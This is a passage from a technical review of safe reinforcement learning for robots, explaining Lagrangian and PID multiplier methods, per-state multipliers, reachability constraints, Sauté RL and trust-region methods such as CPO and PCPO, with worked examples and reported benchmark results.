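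They tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks with a camera on the front of the robot. Training lasted one million steps, or two million for the four-legged Doggo. The final policies had fewer violations than those of LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, two earlier methods that also learn a world model from images but limit only the total cost. The method also had fewer total violations during training in all but one task, and its reward was similar to theirs. In a task where the robot had to push a box, all three earned less reward than methods without a world model, perhaps because the box blocked the camera's view.

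Violations still occurred, and Zhan and colleagues consider them unavoidable. A front camera cannot show a hazard behind the robot, and the world model sometimes misclassifies a dangerous image as safe. This error then carries over to the barrier function, the policy and the imagined practice.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) return to safety filters in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They train a classifier to recognise failures in the latent states of a world model, then approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function in that latent space. The resulting filter can guard against failures that are easy to see but hard to write as an equation, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. It can override a human operator as well as a learned policy. However, its safe set is computed for the world model, so it protects the real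 robot only to the extent that the model matches the robot's actual behaviour.

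## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A designer who has no model, simulator or trusted safe set can still penalise the agent for each violation during training. The penalty requires only the cost that the environment returns, and it works with almost any learning algorithm because it changes only the training objective. The trained policy runs without a filter, which avoids the search that made ISSA too slow for a real walking robot.

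The approach also scales to large robots. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid with the simplest version of the method, and the humanoid exceeded its speed limit on an average of 0.5 steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) notes that in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym, such simple methods matched or outperformed CPO, a more complex trust-region method. The main drawback is that the agent learns what is dangerous by doing it, so these methods aim for safety after convergence.

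### From a fixed penalty to a multiplier

The simplest approach is to maximise $J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. If the weight is too small, the agent violates the constraints when doing so earns more reward, and if it is too large, the robot may hardly move. The right value differs between tasks and can change as the agent learns to earn more reward.

Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the weight during training. They use the function

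$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

and look for the policy that maximises its lowest value over all $\lambda\ge0$. If a policy is over the budget $d$, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ can make $\mathcal{L}$ as low as one likes, so that policy cannot win. If a policy is within the budget, the lowest value is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda=0$. The winner is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the budget, which is the solution of the CMDP.

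In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(\nabla J-\lambda\nabla J_C\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+K_I\,(J_C-d)\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network and $\eta$ and $K_I$ are step sizes. The first update improves the policy at the current price of cost. The second raises the price if the policy is over budget and lowers it if the policy is under.

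Under certain assumptions, this procedure converges to the best policy within the budget. But the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that training may produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

Some methods handle a limit $w$ on each step by subtracting $\lambda(C_t-w)$ from the reward at every step, as Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey. With a single multiplier, this still constrains only the average, because steps below $w$ offset steps above it. Counting only the excess, $\max(C_t-w,0)$, with a budget of zero prevents this offsetting. But then $J_C-d$ is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall, and a few early accidents can leave the agent overcautious for the rest of training.

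### Why the cost oscillates

Suppose the budget is 25, $K_I=0.05$, and each policy update changes the cost by $20(1-\lambda)$. With no penalty, pursuing reward raises the cost by 20 per update. At $\lambda=1$ the cost stays constant, and at $\lambda=2$ it falls by 20 per update. Training starts with a cost of 45 and a multiplier of zero. The middle columns of this table show the results of the standard update, and the last two add a correction explained below.

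| Update | Cost, standard | $\lambda$, standard | Cost, corrected | $\lambda$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 | 45 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 45 | 2 | 35 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 20 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 17.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 23.8 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 28.1 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 45 | 1 | 27.2 | 1.13 |

At update 3 the cost is on budget, but the multiplier is still at its peak, so the cost drops to 5. By the time the cost rises back to 25, the multiplier has fallen to zero, so there is no penalty to prevent another overshoot. This cycle repeats forever, and its average cost is exactly the budget of 25 even though a third of the policies exceed the budget by 20.

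Stooke and colleagues saw the same oscillation in real training runs, with the multiplier lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. The standard multiplier update is an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error, because $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations. Integral controllers oscillate in this way when they are badly tuned.

The remedy is also a standard one, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

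$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\}$$

Here $\Delta=J_C-d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds to the current violation immediately. The corrected columns in the table use $K_P=0.025$ and no derivative term, and their second overshoot is about 3 instead of 20.

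The derivative term can act before the budget is exceeded. At update 6 of the standard run, when the cost had just jumped from 5 to 25, a derivative weight of 0.05 would have raised the multiplier from 0 to 1, and the cost would have stayed at 25.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a point to the 12-jointed Doggo. A large $K_I$ also suppressed the oscillations without the proportional term, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the reward. With the proportional term, Doggo kept a steady cost and a high reward on a goal task for values of $K_I$ from about 0.0001 to 0.1. They also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, and learning then stayed almost identical when they multiplied or divided all rewards by 10.

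Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to PID control. In *Saute RL* (2022), it made no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to goals, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with an ordinary multiplier. Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of multiplier with two learning algorithms on eight tasks, and PID gave the lower final cost in 9 of the 16 comparisons, little better than chance. However, they measured finished policies, while the main benefit Stooke and colleagues found was fewer violations during training.

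### A penalty that grows near the limit

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu published in 2019, needs no multiplier update. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

$$J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithmic barrier term, $\log(d-J_C)/t$, falls towards minus infinity as the cost $J_C$ approaches the budget $d$. Its gradient is the same as that of a Lagrangian penalty with the multiplier $1/\big(t\,(d-J_C)\big)$. For a budget of 25 and $t=1$, the multiplier is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 1 at a cost of 24 and 10 at a cost of 24.9. For a given budget and $t$, the multiplier depends only on the present cost, so it cannot lag behind changes in the cost.

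In the example above, where a multiplier of 1 balances reward and cost, training would settle at a cost of 24 and leave one unit of the budget unused. A larger $t$ narrows this gap but makes the penalty more abrupt. The logarithm is also undefined once the cost exceeds the budget, so the method has to start from a policy within the budget. Stooke and colleagues consider this a problem for randomly initialised agents and for noisy cost estimates, which can exceed the budget by chance.

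### SGPC: a second multiplier that never shrinks

Liu and colleagues trace the oscillation to the moment when the policy becomes safe. The multiplier then starts to fall, the reward dominates the objective, and the policy drifts back into violating the constraint. Their method, the safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC), adds a second multiplier $\mu$ that keeps its value when the policy is safe.

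SGPC is for off-policy learning, which reuses data recorded by earlier policies and so needs fewer steps in the environment. During each training update, it takes the policy's action $a$ in a recorded state, draws a number of small random changes $\Delta a$, and uses a safety critic $Q_c$ to pick the one that minimises

$$0.1\,\|\Delta a\|_1+\max\{0,\ Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-d\}$$

Leaving the action unchanged is always an option. Suppose the budget is 25 and the critic predicts a cost of 30, so the unchanged action scores 5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the predicted cost to 26 scores 1.02. A change of size 0.5 that lowers it to 24 is selected because it has the lowest score, 0.05.

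SGPC then penalizes the policy by $\mu$ times the distance between its action and the corrected action. $\mu$ rises whenever the search finds a worthwhile correction and never decreases, so the full penalty applies if the policy drifts out of the safe region again. The unrolling safety layer also corrects actions with a critic, but SGPC uses the corrections only as training targets and never changes what the robot does.

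The table gives the reward and cost of the final policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the two learning algorithms. The cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode, and the budget is 25. Each value covers 500 episodes from five training runs.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs), speed limit | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
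| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,521 / 3.0 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Hopper (one leg), speed limit | 932 / 17.1 | 1,128 / 34.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
| Walker (two legs), speed limit | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,974 / 0.5 | 5,697 / 8.9 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| Point robot, goals | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| Car, goals | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
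| Point robot, buttons | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SGPC had the lowest cost on every task and often a high reward, though its reward was lower than both alternatives' on the last two. The second multiplier seems to matter, because when Liu and colleagues kept the corrected actions but removed the penalty, the walker's reward fell from 2,831 to 861 and its cost rose from 1.5 to 14.0. When the cost budget was only 5, SGPC stayed within it on all four tasks they tried, while SAC with the ordinary multiplier did so on one.

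The method is more sensitive to its settings than Liu and colleagues suggest. They compare 16 candidate actions per update on the speed-limit tasks and 64 on the navigation tasks. With 64 candidates on the hopper, the average cost was 41.9, well over the budget. For the point robot, 64 candidates gave a reward of 25.6, while 16, 256 and 1,024 all gave about 20 with a far larger spread, which is consistent with one run in five having failed.

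Single episodes can also exceed the budget when the average cost is within it. The point robot's cost on the goal task had a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes must have exceeded the budget of 25.

### Why one multiplier cannot serve every state

Suppose half of a car's episodes begin on an open road and half begin close behind a slow lorry, and the limit on expected cost is 10. A policy with an expected cost of 0 from the first start and 20 from the second averages exactly 10, so a single multiplier stops rising even though the expected cost behind the lorry is twice the limit. A higher multiplier would help there, but it would also penalise cost more heavily at every other start, including those already within the limit.

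Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give each state its own multiplier. Their method, FAC, trains a neural network $\lambda(s)$ alongside the policy, with the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[v(s)-\lambda(s)\,\big(v_C(s)-d\big)\Big]$$

where $v(s)$ and $v_C(s)$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode that starts in state $s$. The multiplier rises only in states where $v_C(s)$ is above the limit.

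Ma and colleagues describe Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) as state-wise safe, but it limits the expected total cost from each starting state, not the cost of each step. In their Safety Gym tests, the limit allowed unsafe actions on 10% of steps. FAC addresses state-wise constraints in the stricter, per-step sense only when the limit is zero.

The multipliers also help identify states where no policy can satisfy the constraint. If the constraint has slack in a state, the multiplier there should settle at zero. If the constraint holds with equality and limits the reward, the multiplier should settle at a positive value. If every policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, $v_C(s)-d$ is positive at every update and the multiplier grows without bound. For example, with a limit of 10, a lowest achievable cost of 12 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier grows by at least 0.02 per update and reaches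 20 within a thousand updates.

The multiplier network never outputs infinity, so Ma and colleagues chose a threshold, set to 2 in their demonstration. A point-shaped robot had to reach a button among moving blocks. When blocks hemmed it in, the multiplier exceeded 2, and the robot turned round and waited. After the blocks moved away, the multiplier fell to a moderate value while the robot went around an obstacle, then to zero on the final straight stretch.

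The multiplier marks a state as infeasible when the expected cost is over the limit. This does not make disaster certain, since the robot got out of one such state. A large multiplier is also ambiguous, as it also grows in states where a safe policy exists but the agent has yet to find it. Because one network computes the multiplier for all states, an increase in one state can raise it in similar ones.

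Ma and colleagues prove two theorems that compare FAC with a single multiplier. The first is that if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit from each start also meets it on average. FAC therefore chooses from a smaller set of policies, so its best policy cannot earn more than the best one under the average constraint. The second is that, under strong convexity assumptions, FAC's best policy earns at least as much. Where both theorems apply, the two rewards must be equal, and any advantage in practice has to come from easier optimisation. In the experiments, FAC earned more than a single multiplier on speed-limit tasks but less in Safety Gym, where it was much safer.

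### Penalising the approach to danger

In most benchmarks the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns nothing about danger until it takes an unsafe step. This also makes it hard to reach zero violations, because a policy that has become perfectly safe collects no more unsafe steps, and the critic can forget what it learned from earlier ones.

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu et al., 2021) replaces the cost with the safety index from the safe set algorithm. Suppose a robot must stay 1 m from an obstacle and its index is $\phi=1-x-2\dot x$, where $x$ is its distance from the obstacle. At a distance of 4 m and an approach speed of 2 m/s, the index is $1-4+4=1$. This positive value signals danger while the robot is still 3 m from breaking the rule.

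Ma and colleagues' safe set actor-critic (SSAC) imposes ISSA's condition on the next index, $\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-m,\ 0\}$. It trains a network on recorded steps to predict the difference between the two sides, and uses a multiplier for each state to push the policy towards actions that satisfy the condition. SSAC therefore doesn't need a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but it does need to observe distances and relative speeds. It also needs a valid index, which Ma and colleagues took from ISSA's design rule. That rule depends on the robot's physical limits, so SSAC assumes more than an ordinary penalty does.

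On four Safety Gym tasks with a point robot, SSAC made a few violations early in training and then none. CPO and two methods with a single multiplier never quite eliminated violations, although their cost limit was zero. SSAC got about as much reward as ISSA and learned faster. The other methods got more reward, partly by driving straight through hazards.

In a second test, a simulated car turned left at a busy intersection. Ma and colleagues could not run ISSA there because the traffic simulator cannot reset its vehicles, which shows why learning the constraint is useful in practice. They report zero violations in all environments, but about 0.5% of the steps in this task had a cost. They attribute these costs to a flaw in the simulator, in which other cars sometimes drove into theirs after it had stopped. The explanation is plausible, but a real car would also encounter careless drivers.

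#### Learning the index as well

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, adjust the safety index during training instead of fixing it in advance. Where no action satisfies the constraint, the multiplier would grow without bound, so their method, FAC-SIS, caps it at a preset value. At the cap, the violation dominates the objective. FAC-SIS changes the index to reduce that violation, which removes states where the constraint cannot be satisfied. It updates the policy fastest, the multipliers more slowly and the index slowest, so that the faster ones have time to adapt to the slower ones.

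FAC-SIS was the only method in the comparison with no violations on any Safety Gym task. A safety index based on distance alone did worst, and a hand-tuned one failed when the obstacles were large. Ma and colleagues also tested FAC-SIS on a simple example where they could compute the largest safe set, and the learned set lay inside it but did not fill it. They describe the method as needing no valid index in advance, but someone must still supply the index's formula, because the algorithm tunes only its three constants.

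AutoCost, from the Carnegie Mellon group behind ISSA, uses an evolutionary algorithm to find an extra cost to add to the one that the environment returns. The algorithm keeps and varies the candidates whose trained policies violate the constraint least. A good extra cost can penalise states that come before a violation, much as a safety index does, without anyone working out the formula. However, evaluating each candidate takes a training run. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee for AutoCost, SSAC or ordinary Lagrangian methods.

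### Constraining the worst future violation

Reachability theory offers a constraint that needs no formula for the index. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let $h(s)$ be positive when a state breaks the rule and define the worst violation that policy $\pi$ will ever cause from state $s$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t)=\max\{h(s),\ V_h^{\pi}(s')\}$$

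The second form lets a network learn the value from single steps, as an ordinary critic does. Earlier reachability methods computed this value for the safest possible policy, which ignores reward. Yu and colleagues compute it for the policy being learned and require $V_h^{\pi}(s)\le0$. The policy can then maximize reward inside the safe set, and the constraint limits its actions only at the edge.

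The states from which a violation is unavoidable need not be known in advance, because the multipliers identify them during training. In these states, $\lambda(s)$ rises to a large cap and the reward becomes negligible beside the penalty, so the policy is trained to keep the worst violation small.

Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if the number of states is finite, the dynamics are deterministic and the step sizes shrink at the right rates. If the starting states cover the largest feasible set, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe throughout that set.

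The trained version, however, adds a discount factor, which limits how far ahead the constraint reaches. Suppose $h$ is $-1$ now and will become $+1$ in $n$ steps. The discounted value is then $2\gamma^n-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is positive up to 68 steps before the violation, but with $\gamma=0.9$ only up to 6. A heavy vehicle that needs more steps than that to stop would look safe until it could no longer stop in time.

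For a simple system with two state variables, the learned safe set closely matched the one a numerical solver computed. In a harder test, a simulated drone had to follow a circular path while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 m above the ground, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. With the method, the drone always stayed within the height limits and closely followed the parts of the circle inside them. A policy with a barrier-function constraint was also safe, but it only flew back and forth horizontally. One with a safety-index constraint flew above the upper limit, and policies trained with an ordinary multiplier or a fixed penalty earned more reward by leaving the band.

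Yu and colleagues set the constants of the barrier function and the index by rule of thumb, so the comparison shows that a badly chosen index is dangerous more than it shows that every index is flawed. In Safety Gym, including a task with Doggo, their method had the fewest violations at the end of training. It had more violations than some other methods at the start because it explores the edge of the safe set instead of staying well inside it.

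#### Returning to safety, and coping with chance

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify two weaknesses. The first is that a policy that minimises the worst violation may never return to the safe set. Suppose a robot is 5 cm inside a forbidden zone, and the only way out leads through a point 6 cm deep. Its worst violation is 5 if it stays and 6 if it leaves, so the policy stays forever. Ganai and colleagues instead minimise the discounted sum of violations. With $\gamma=0.99$, this sum is 500 for staying and about 11 for leaving. They prove that, in a deterministic environment with $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the best policy returns to the safe set whenever that is possible.

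The second weakness is that the earlier method assumes deterministic dynamics. With chance involved, a state is no longer simply safe or doomed, so Ganai and colleagues estimate the probability $p(s)$ that the agent will ever break the rule:

$$p(s)=\max\{\mathbb{1}[s\text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}[p(s')]\}$$

RESPO, a method by Ganai and colleagues, weights the reward by $1-p(s)$ and the future cost by $p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of a violation from state $s$ under the safest policy. In a state with a 10% risk, the reward therefore has a weight of 0.9 and the future cost a weight of 0.1. They report few or no violations on several sets of simulated robots.

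In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates a policy, identifies the region in which it is safe, and improves it by maximising reward inside that region and minimising danger outside. They prove that the region never shrinks between rounds and that the policy converges to the best safe one. The algorithm had zero violations in their experiments on low-dimensional tasks, but on high-dimensional ones they claim only that it had fewer violations than other methods.

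### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

An ordinary policy cannot tell whether it has already used up its budget, so it behaves the same way after nine collisions as after none. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C_t}{\gamma}$$

The division by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. As long as $z$ stays at or above zero, the discounted cost of the episode so far is within $d$. Once $z$ drops below zero, the agent receives a large penalty instead of its reward. This gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a multiplier, which any standard algorithm can try to solve. Yu and colleagues note that their method can handle budgets in the same way, by treating a negative remaining budget as the violation.

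Safety "almost surely" means that an episode stays within the budget with probability one, not just on average. The budget still limits the total over the episode, so the constraint is state-wise only when the budget is zero.

The phrase also describes the ideal solution with an infinite penalty, not what a network learns. On the car task in *Sauté RL*, the method's mean cost during training was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and 19.88 with no safety constraint. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, whereas a tenth of the episodes with the ordinary multiplier had a cost of 51 or more. But a mean of 0.22 implies that the remaining episodes, at most 1% of the total, had an average cost of at least 22.

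## Trust-region updates under a cumulative cost limit

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit, and nothing bounds how unsafe the policies before then can be. Trust-region methods restrict how far the policy can move in one update, which makes it possible to prove bounds on how far the next policy's expected cost can exceed the limit and how much reward it can lose. They also compute the weight on the cost from scratch for each update, so there is no running multiplier that could overshoot and no multiplier step size to tune.

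*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) brought trust-region updates to safe reinforcement learning. Its method, CPO, adds a cost limit to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which has no safety constraints.

### Predicting a new policy from old data

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. It is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, minus the expected return from following $\pi$ from $s$. If a robot's expected return from its current state is 50, but 53 if it first steps left, stepping left has an advantage of 3. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ is the same difference, with total cost in place of return, so a positive value means the action is more dangerous than usual.

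The advantages of an old policy $\pi$ determine the return of any new policy $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, weighted so that later states count less. The agent only has data on the states that the old policy visited, so TRPO replaces $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_\pi$. The resulting estimate, called the surrogate, is accurate as long as the two policies act alike.

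TRPO measures how alike they are with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. Robot policies often draw each motor command from a normal distribution. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $m$, the divergence is $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. TRPO keeps the average divergence over the visited states below a limit $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, the value Achiam and colleagues used, the mean command for a single motor can shift by about 14% of its standard deviation.

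Each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta$$

For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the network's weights, the objective changes by about $g^\top\Delta\theta$, where $g$ is its gradient, and the divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives. The best step is then

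$$\Delta\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g$$

For a network with 9,000 weights, $H$ would have 81 million entries. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how the conjugate gradient method approximates $H^{-1}g$ using only products of $H$ with vectors. Because the step is approximate, TRPO then runs a line search, which shortens the step until the surrogate actually improves and the divergence is within $\delta$. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) states that without this check, an occasional large step causes a catastrophic loss of performance.

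### CPO and its worst-case bound

CPO adds one condition to the TRPO problem. The surrogate cost of the new policy must be within the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d$$

With a budget of 25, a current cost of 19 and $\gamma=0.99$, the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage of at most 0.06.

The true cost can be higher than the surrogate because the new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues bound the difference in three steps:

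1. Let $\epsilon_C$ be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Using the wrong state distribution then causes an error of at most $\epsilon_C\,\|\rho_{\pi'}-\rho_\pi\|_1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Small changes in the actions add up over an episode and lead the robot to different states. The distance $\|\rho_{\pi'}-\rho_\pi\|_1$ is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the summed difference in their action probabilities.
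3. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, that average is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside the trust region.

Multiplying these together gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The same expression, with the reward advantage in place of the cost advantage, limits how much return an update can lose. This bound requires the current policy to satisfy the cost limit. Keeping the policy unchanged is then an allowed update with a surrogate gain of zero, so the best allowed update has a surrogate gain of at least zero.

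### Solving for the step

CPO approximates the cost condition by a straight line, just as TRPO does with the reward. If $b$ is the gradient of the cost and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess over the budget, the update solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top\Delta\theta\le0,\quad \tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta\le\delta$$

and, when some step satisfies both conditions, the solution has the form

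$$\Delta\theta=\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$$

Here $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint, and $\lambda$ sets the step length. With one constraint, both have closed-form solutions.

If the policy is so far over budget that no step inside the trust region can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes the recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as possible:

$$\Delta\theta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

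Either way, a line search then shortens the step if the sampled data show that it breaks a condition.

For example, suppose a policy has two weights, the trust region is a circle of radius 1, the reward gradient is $(4,3)$, the cost gradient is $(10,0)$ and the budget is 25. The table shows each method's step, the predicted change in reward and the predicted new cost. The last column is for a method explained below.

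| Current cost | TRPO | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | (0.8, 0.6): +5.0, cost 27 | (0.6, 0.8): +4.8, cost 25 | (0.6, 0.6): +4.2, cost 25 |
| 30 | (0.8, 0.6): +5.0, cost 38 | (−0.5, 0.87): +0.6, cost 25 | (−0.5, 0.6): −0.2, cost 25 |
| 37 | (0.8, 0.6): +5.0, cost 45 | (−1, 0): −4.0, cost 27 | (−1.2, 0.6): −3.0, cost 25 |

When the starting policy has a cost of 19, CPO gives up very little reward to stay within the budget. At a starting cost of 30, it can return to the budget and still gain some reward. At 37, it has to use the recovery step, which loses a lot of reward and still leaves the policy over budget.

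### PCPO: improve first, then project

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the update in two. The method, PCPO, first takes the TRPO step as if there were no cost limit. If the result is over budget, PCPO moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised limit:

$$\Delta\theta=\Delta\theta_{\text{TRPO}}-\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{c+b^\top\Delta\theta_{\text{TRPO}}}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\Big\}\,L^{-1}b$$

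The matrix $L$ determines what "nearest" means. It is either the identity, which measures distance between the weights, or $H$, which measures how differently the policies act. PCPO also has a bound on how much reward each update can lose and how far it can exceed the cost limit.

PCPO doesn't need a separate recovery step, because the projection can start from any cost. However, the projection can end outside the trust region, where the linear prediction is less reliable. This happens in the last row of the table, where the step length is 1.34. PCPO can also gain less reward than CPO when both are feasible, since it doesn't look for a better direction along the edge of the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PCPO's split update is simpler than CPO's but enforces the limit only after the reward step.

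### Why the cost still exceeds the limit

CPO's bound is too loose to enforce a budget. With the settings Achiam and colleagues used, $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, it allows an excess of about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$, whereas the budgets in their experiments were between 0.1 and 10. A robot that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 200, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds 0.036.

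Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy within the budget if the first one was. It adds the worst-case error to the surrogate cost before comparing the sum with the limit, but its steps would be tiny. Suppose the policy is one unit under budget and $\epsilon_C=0.1$ in the error term. Even if the surrogate cost does not rise, the mean command for one motor could shift by at most 0.025% of its standard deviation. Achiam and colleagues chose a larger trust region, which allows a shift of 14%, so that the robot could learn in a reasonable time.

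The bound also assumes an exact solution to the surrogate problem, which CPO only approximates. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) shows that the linear approximation can add up to $L_C\,\delta$ to the cost, where $L_C$ measures how sharply the cost curves inside the trust region. This result assumes exact gradients, and $L_C$ is unknown for neural network policies.

In practice, the gradients and the current cost are estimated from samples. A batch of 50,000 steps contains only 50 humanoid episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost had a standard deviation of 14 between episodes, the estimated average would have a standard error of about 2, so a policy that was over a budget of 10 could easily appear to be under it. The line search cannot detect this error because it uses the same data. Achiam and colleagues saw a related problem with the ant and the humanoid, where one way of estimating the cost advantages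 greatly overestimated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.

To leave some room for these errors, they add an extra cost equal to the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small network learns to make this prediction during training. The cost also gives the agent some warning before the first unsafe step.

### The original experiments

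Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a point-shaped robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running around a large circle but had to stay in a narrow strip across its middle. In the Gather task, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. They compared CPO with a Lagrange multiplier method that used the same kind of trust-region step, so the main difference was how each method set the weight on the cost.

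CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, generally without reducing the reward. With an adaptive multiplier, the cost usually ended within the limit, but the multiplier often over- or undercorrected during training. With the ant in the Circle task, the cost looked under control until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost jumped faster than the multiplier could rise. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could reduce the reward substantially. A fixed penalty was even harder to set, since a weight of 1 let the ant accumulate huge costs and a weight of 5 stopped it from learning the task.

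Most of these comparisons used the cost with the extra prediction term. When Achiam and colleagues measured the true cost, CPO without the extra term exceeded the limit only slightly, and adding the term removed almost all of that excess. But the limits applied to total cost. Each step outside the strip cost 1 and the budget for the ant and the humanoid was 10, so both robots could leave the strip several times per episode and still satisfy the constraint.

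### SB-TRPO: a budget of zero without constant recovery

A budget of zero turns the limit on the total cost into a limit on every time step. But until the policy is almost perfectly safe, no update inside the trust region can reach a cost of zero, so CPO keeps making recovery updates that ignore the reward. Wagner and colleagues found that on a task where a car drives in a circle, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it.

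They also give an example in which CPO never recovers the lost reward. Suppose a robot can enter a room that contains a reward but also allows a harmful action. The best policy enters the room and avoids that action. But CPO never increases the probability of entering, because entering more often at first raises the risk of harm. If the untrained robot enters the room 10% of the time, it ends up with at most a tenth of the reward it could have earned.

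Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible reduction in cost. It calculates the TRPO step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the recovery step for cost, $\Delta_c$, then blends them:

$$\Delta\theta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c$$

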